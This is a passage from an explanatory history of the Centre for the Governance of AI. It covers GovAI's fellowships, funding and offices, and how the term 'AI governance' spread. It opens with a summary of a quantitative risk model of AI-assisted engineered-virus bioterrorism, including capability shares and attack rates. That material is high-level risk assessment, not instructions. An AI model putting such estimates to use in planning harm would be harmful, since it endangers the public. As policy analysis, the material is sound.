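AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test scores don't measure how likely an attack is. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate that likelihood from the scores. He considered only attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic, so the estimate excludes state programmes and anthrax attacks.

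Righetti identified three barriers that make such attacks very unlikely today: finding a suitable virus, making it in a laboratory, and carrying out the plan without being stopped. In his main scenario, AI weakens the last two. He set two testable conditions for this. In a randomised trial, AI would have to enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise an influenza virus. A panel of experts would also have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

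The model multiplies six quantities:

1. The number of people with a given level of training. There are roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in the subjects above, and 200 million others.
2. The share who could make the virus in a laboratory, which is about 20%, 1% and 0.1% for the three groups at present.
3. An adjustment for the people whom the authorities or other defences would stop.
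4. The share who would try in a given year: about 0.3 in a million for the biologists, 0.03 for the graduates and 0.01 for everyone else.
5. The chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, about 20%.
6. The number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million.

For the AI scenario, Righetti raised the share who could make the virus to 40%, 11% and 1%. He also doubled the share who would try, except among the biologists, and kept his other assumptions the same. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups less likely to try.

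Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The brackets in the table contain 90% ranges.

| Estimate | At present | With AI help in the lab and in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
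| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Multiplying the central figures gives different answers from Righetti's. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths, for example, works out to 3,750 deaths a year rather than 2,000. Righetti ran simulations that draw the inputs from ranges, and the middle result of a simulation needn't equal the product of the middle inputs.

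The extra 12,000 expected deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion in damage, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If AI also helped people find new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year. These figures apply only if nobody adds further safeguards.

The ranges are so wide that the low end of Righetti's AI scenario equals his central estimate for today, so it would be a mistake to quote "1% a year" as a measurement. The ratio between the two scenarios is probably more reliable than either figure alone. If Righetti is wrong about how often attacks become epidemics, or how many people an epidemic kills, the error affects both scenarios and hardly changes the ratio. The reviewers also estimated a sixfold increase. But the ratio does depend on how many of the newly capable people would want to attack anyone, and there is very little historical evidence about that.

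The condition in the scenario may also be met soon. In a separate forecasting study with GovAI researchers, language models had already passed biological capability thresholds that experts hadn't expected them to reach until after 2030.

### The fellowships

GovAI's best-known training scheme grew out of the 2019 summer fellowship. Emma Bluemke, who later ran it, inherited a four-person cohort with very little structure. The scheme now lasts three months and runs several times a year. Each fellow works on a research project with a supervisor, attends seminars and question sessions with experts, and gets help with career plans. A separate scheme offers one-year posts to "research scholars" and had 15 of them in 2025.

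GovAI's annual reports show how fast the fellowship and the organisation grew:

| Year | Fellows | Fellowship applications | Full-time staff at year end | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | not given | not given | not given |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | about 20 | $3.9m |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 30 | $6.07m |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 40 | $11.9m |

GovAI reports 74 fellows for 2025 in Garfinkel's introduction but 81 in the chapter on training. The higher figure is very likely correct. GovAI describes it as a 125% increase on the previous year's 36, which comes to exactly 81. It also describes its plan for around 100 fellows in 2026 as an increase of nearly 25%, which fits 81 much better than 74.

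About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. In an earlier survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by half. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the training. The survey figures are the fellows' own guesses, and GovAI now has more than 200 applicants for every place, so the people it selects would often have done well anyway.

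The fellowship helps GovAI find staff. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) profiles 36 people who took part between January and April, and at least five were on GovAI's team by November. GovAI has also begun to look beyond researchers, planning a summer 2026 track for people with experience in communications, operations and similar work because organisations in the field were short of them.

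### Money and offices

Open Philanthropy has remained the main funder, as it was at Oxford. In early 2024, GovAI expected a new Open Philanthropy commitment to cover most of GovAI's expenses for two years. Open Philanthropy's *GovAI General Support November 2024* (2024) records a grant of $400,000, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another of $2.8m, nearly a quarter of what GovAI spent in 2025. Both followed other grants made a month earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many small donors also contributed in 2025.

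GovAI has wanted a wider range of donors for some time. In its report on 2023, it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser during 2024, and a year later it planned to hire one in 2025. Refusing company money protects its independence from the industry but makes it harder to rely less on one foundation.

GovAI spent $11.9m in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. About 60% went on staff and fellows and 20% on premises and equipment, including fitting out a new office. After leaving the university, GovAI had stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI. In April 2025 it moved to King's Cross in central London to be closer to policymakers and to a larger pool of possible recruits. It had 40 full-time staff at the end of that year, which made it about as big as the whole of FHI had been at its peak.

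The move into Washington took longer. GovAI hoped in early 2024 to hire one or two researchers there, but spent comparatively little time on American policy that year. Its first Washington fellowship began in October 2025 with 13 fellows, and 17 more came in summer 2026. GovAI announced a permanent office there on 13 November 2026. By then, three groups had completed its part-time course for people who work in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks. The American policy research team then had five people, and GovAI hopes to expand it to dozens.

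## How far the name set the field's label

In FHI's final report, Sandberg wrote that with the Program and its research agenda the field had "a name, a plan, and a home". FHI was his employer and was closing, so he had reason to present a thriving field as part of its legacy. He did caution that FHI was often not the only early actor on a subject, and that many people elsewhere in its network did most of the field-building. He dates both the Program and the agenda to 2017, but the agenda he cites came out in 2018, and in autumn 2017 FHI was still calling the draft an "AI Strategy research agenda".

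Evidence from the period shows that Dafoe's team did not coin the term "AI governance". There is fairly good evidence that the team made it the usual term among people worried about extreme risks from AI, but hardly any that it did so for everybody else.

### Earlier uses of the phrase

In May 2017, months before FHI announced the Program, Open Philanthropy awarded $1,536,222 to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles. The grant page is titled *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. Two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, planned to hire two fellows for three years to study "governance and policy issues related to advanced artificial intelligence".

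Two months later Open Philanthropy funded Dafoe's own research at Yale, which Good Ventures lists as "Research on the Global Politics of AI". After Dafoe moved to Oxford, Open Philanthropy again described the subject as "global politics". Open Philanthropy, the main funder of this work, therefore seems to have used "AI governance" for a group at UCLA before using it for Dafoe's group. It could have retitled the UCLA grant's web page later, so the heading alone is weak evidence, but the grant's description also includes the word "governance".

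UCLA wasn't entirely separate from the Oxford circle. Helen Toner investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and later belonged to the Centre's network, so she and Dafoe's team could easily have picked up the word from each other. *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017), from Harvard, is a clearer case of independent use. It started from a different problem, the concern that AI systems are "black boxes" that leave consumers and policymakers knowing far less than developers, and proposed a governance framework to narrow that gap. A computing journal published it on 1 November 2017, five weeks before Dafoe defined the AI governance problem at the machine-learning conference in Long Beach, so the phrase can't have come from that talk.

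Urs Gasser was also executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, has copied an announcement in which Gasser thanks the "Ethics and Governance of AI Fund" for supporting the center's joint initiative with the MIT Media Lab. Like the Program, the fund dates from 2017 and has "Governance of AI" in its name.

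"AI governance" was an easy phrase to arrive at. Businesses already had corporate governance and data governance, lawyers and engineers had argued for years about internet governance, and FHI's staff had been discussing the governance of existential risks since at least early 2016. Several groups probably combined "AI" with "governance" without knowing or caring who had done it first.

### From "policy and strategy" to "governance"

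The organisations closest to FHI took longer to adopt the term than Sandberg's account suggests. Open Philanthropy wrote of "strategic and policy considerations" in May 2016, when it made risks from advanced AI a priority, and wanted more institutions to study them. Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, divided the dangers into misalignment risks, where AI systems don't reliably do what people want, and "strategic risks", which depend on how influential people and institutions react to advanced AI. Most of what Dafoe would call AI governance falls in the second category.

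80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as possible, used similar words. *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017) is its podcast interview with FHI's policy researcher, from 6 June. The next day 80,000 Hours published the career guide that Brundage had written for it.

Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He said he wrote "societal" rather than "governmental" because many of the people who make policy, in this broad sense, work outside government. "AI strategy" meant the study of the biggest policy questions, such as whether a few people or many should have access to AI. These definitions cover almost everything in Dafoe's idea of AI governance from six months later. The subject already had a usable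 name, but "governance" needs less explaining than "policy" to include decisions made outside government, which may be one reason it caught on.

Even a founding member of the Program was using the older terms shortly before it launched. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, in which he argued that much of the work on concrete policies would have to wait until researchers had made more progress on the strategic questions. His advice to many people who wanted to help was to build their skills and get into influential positions in the meantime.

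Dafoe was still using all three words in January 2019, when he gave a talk called *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* at a conference on beneficial AI. He defined governance in two ways. In the descriptive sense, it is "the processes by which decisions are made and implemented", including norms, policies, institutions and laws. In the normative sense, it is a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones.

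Suppose three companies are racing to release a risky system and no law applies to them. This is AI governance in the descriptive sense, because the companies' habits and competitive pressure determine what happens, but in the normative sense governance is missing. Much of the phrase's later reach comes from the descriptive sense, which covers both a bank's rules for its chatbot and a treaty between great powers.

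Dafoe's talk also used "policy" more narrowly than Brundage had. Brundage used "AI policy" as the broad term and treated strategy as one part of it. In Dafoe's slides, the governance of AI is the broad term, and policy is the one of its four parts that turns long-term goals into near-term action.

80,000 Hours took years to adopt the term "AI governance". In January 2019 it published *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. One of the career paths it recommended most strongly was called *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* in August 2018 and still had that name in October 2021, after GovAI had left Oxford. At some point 80,000 Hours added GovAI to Brundage's guide and described it as an institute "focused on long-term AI policy". The organisation's advice appeared under the newer term only after the release of ChatGPT, in *How to pursue a career in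 AI governance and coordination*.

The change came sooner on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The EA Forum's *Governance of artificial intelligence* page collects posts on the subject from different years, and a selection of their titles gives a rough idea of the timing:

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy |
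| June 2018 | The role of existing institutions in AI strategy |
| November 2019 | AI policy careers in the EU |
| May 2020 | AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans |
| July 2020 | Fireside chat on AI governance |
| September 2020 | AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact |
| November 2021 | AI Governance Course — Curriculum and Application |

The two posts about careers in Europe are especially useful because they cover nearly the same subject and were written only six months apart. Anderljung and Garfinkel's 2020 "fireside chat" and Dafoe's 2020 essay on opportunity and impact came directly from the Centre. Forum users have since also filed the older "policy and strategy" posts under "AI governance". The switch wasn't complete, since a "Singapore AI Policy Career Guide" was posted in 2021, but 2020 is a better date for it than 2017.

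Definitions are better evidence than timing, which can't by itself show that the community got the term from Dafoe rather than from Harvard or general usage. In 2017 Dafoe spoke of "norms, policies, and institutions", and in the 2018 agenda he asked how humanity could best "navigate the transition" to advanced AI. By July 2022 the EA Forum was defining AI governance as the study of "norms, policies, and institutions that can help humanity navigate the transition". Whoever wrote that definition had almost certainly read Dafoe or someone quoting him.

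In December 2020 Open Philanthropy gave its own definition, which began "local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions". That looks like an expanded version of Dafoe's list, though the resemblance is looser. *Components of Strategic Clarity*, a post from July 2022, measures the field's progress from when Dafoe's agenda appeared. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the Oxford team established both the phrase and its meaning within the AI safety community. It took about three years, and the team had help from its main funder.

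### How the phrase could have spread

Funding was probably one of the most effective ways the label spread. After the Centre left Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of $2,537,600 to GovAI for "building the field of AI governance research", including a supply of people trained to enter it. Researchers who apply to a foundation usually describe their projects in its terms, so a label that a large funder adopts can spread to people who have had no contact with GovAI. In its 2020 overview, Open Philanthropy also gave GovAI as an example of two kinds of work it wanted more of: research into which goals are worth pursuing, and finding and training capable people.

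"Governance" became part of job titles, but alongside "policy" and "strategy", two of the words it was supposed to have replaced. Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in "AI Governance and Policy", according to *Luke Muehlhauser* by Natália, Crowley and Kristoffersson. Dafoe's homepage lists his position at Google DeepMind as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance.

GovAI's fellowships must have helped too, since every fellow leaves with the phrase on their CV and goes on to use it with colleagues. The organisations that hired the Centre's early staff seem less likely to have spread it. Several went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jade Leung went to the AI Security Institute, but neither organisation has "governance" in its name. Former staff may well have taken the Centre's ideas with them without necessarily keeping its vocabulary.

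The influence of the web address is harder to judge. Dafoe's team put governance.ai on its slides in 2017 and 2019, and an address like that makes a small organisation look like the home of the whole subject. There is no evidence of how often newcomers searching for the field found GovAI, or whether this changed what anyone called the work.

Later organisations with similar names pose the same difficulty. Oxford's Martin School, which funded most of FHI's early work, now has an AI Governance Initiative. A connection between the initiative and GovAI is plausible because they share a city, a subject and a circle of researchers. But by the time the initiative opened, "AI governance" was an ordinary description of its work, so its founders could have chosen the name without thinking of GovAI.

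### Companies, the United Nations and the press

GovAI's sense of "AI governance" was never the most common one. In 2017 Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy was about highly capable future systems. Most of the work dealt with matters such as driverless cars and drones. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, the funder that had done the most to promote GovAI's version of the subject, called AI governance a "large tent". It acknowledged that relatively few people in the field shared its focus on AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

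Many people now treat AI governance as a branch of compliance, meaning the rules, checks and tools that an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or buys. The IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy specialists, publishes a glossary for people who do this work. *Key terms for AI governance* (2023) has grown to 99 entries, including "AI audit", "AI assurance" and "accountability". *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms* (2026) covers the subject from the position of a company's chief data officer and pays particular attention to AI agents. A chief data officer might need to know which agents can read customer records, who approved them, and who is accountable for their mistakes. These are questions about governance in Dafoe's descriptive sense, but they have little to do with races between great powers.

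This corporate use has its own obvious origin in data governance, which companies had practised for years. When they began to buy AI systems, they gave the work of governing them to many of the same people, who could call it AI governance without having heard of FHI.

International bodies also came to the phrase "AI governance" in their own way. Diplomats were familiar with "global governance" and had spent years negotiating over internet governance. By August 2023 the United Nations was calling for papers on "global AI governance", in a notice that a user shared on the EA Forum. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, uses "AI governance" for its own meetings and reports. GovAI's researchers have advised governments and international organisations, so they may have influenced what some officials mean by the term, though the officials are much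 less likely to have learned it from them.

Some journalists who wrote about GovAI's funder didn't use the label either. In March 2019, the headline of Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* described the cause as "AI security". By then, Open Philanthropy had given more than $110m to work on AI risks, including $55m to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

### Counting the publications

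Academic publications on AI governance have become much more common since 2018, but the available studies don't show who was responsible. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, to trace trends in AI governance research.

Dafoe's team at the Program was far too small to have directly produced the growth in publications. Machine learning was also improving quickly in those years and spreading into products, which gave lawyers, ethicists and management scholars their own reasons to write about controlling it.

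*Responsible AI Governance* (2024) reviews a small set of English-language articles published from 2013 to 2023. It searched Google Scholar and four other databases for "governance" combined with "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and 61 papers remained after screening. The lowest annual count was four, in 2018, and the 2023 count was 27, or 44% of the total. This surge in the year after ChatGPT's release suggests that events in the industry mattered more than the name a research centre chose in 2017. The literature was also still fairly abstract, with 42 discussions or literature studies and 19 empirical papers.

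Neither study directly counts uses of the phrase. Kim and colleagues analysed research on a topic, and the search in *Responsible AI Governance* would pick up any paper that contained both words, even if it was about using AI to govern something else. The reviewers had to remove papers on environmental governance and climate change for this reason. Such a search would also miss a paper on "AI policy" that never used the word "governance".

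Measuring GovAI's influence would require counting the exact phrase by year, sorting the uses by meaning, and checking how many papers cite Dafoe or his colleagues. If GovAI had set the label for everyone, citations in early papers on company compliance and UN negotiations should often lead back to Oxford. Harvard's independent use of the label makes this doubtful, and the origins of "governance" in business and diplomacy make it more doubtful.

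### New qualifiers, and "policy" again

As the phrase spread, people in GovAI's part of the field began to add words to it. Muehlhauser wrote about "longtermist AI governance" in 2021, and other researchers preferred "long-term" or "transformative" AI governance. Outsiders had started using "AI governance" more broadly just as the community settled on it. The community needed the qualifiers because readers could no longer tell from "AI governance" alone that the subject was extreme risks from advanced systems.

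LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, uses another version of the field's label in its title. It covers nine terms for the means of influencing AI, including "strategy", "policy" and "governance", and four for different approaches within the field. There is even more confusion over what is being governed, and the review lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. LawAI concludes that the community may eventually have to commit to some terms more deliberately.

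Specialities have also split off under their own names. Work on regulating computing power is now called "compute governance", and "technical AI governance" covers the engineering that rules depend on, such as methods for testing a model, tracing how people use it, or verifying that a developer is keeping to an agreement. In September 2022, a post on the EA Forum argued that AI governance needed this kind of technical work. In 2017, "governance" mainly distinguished the political problem from the engineering one, so "technical AI governance" would have sounded almost contradictory.

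GovAI has moved back towards one of the older terms, at least in Washington. When it announced its permanent office there in November 2026, it called itself "one of the first AI policy think tanks". The announcement uses "AI policy" about ten times and never uses "AI governance". GovAI's part-time course there is the "US AI Policy Program", and its Washington fellowship is meant to speed up "AI policy careers". The wording probably reflects the audience more than any change of subject, since people in Washington already work on policy and know what a policy think tank is. In its report on 2025, GovAI still measured the success of its fellowship by how many former fellows had jobs in "AI governance".
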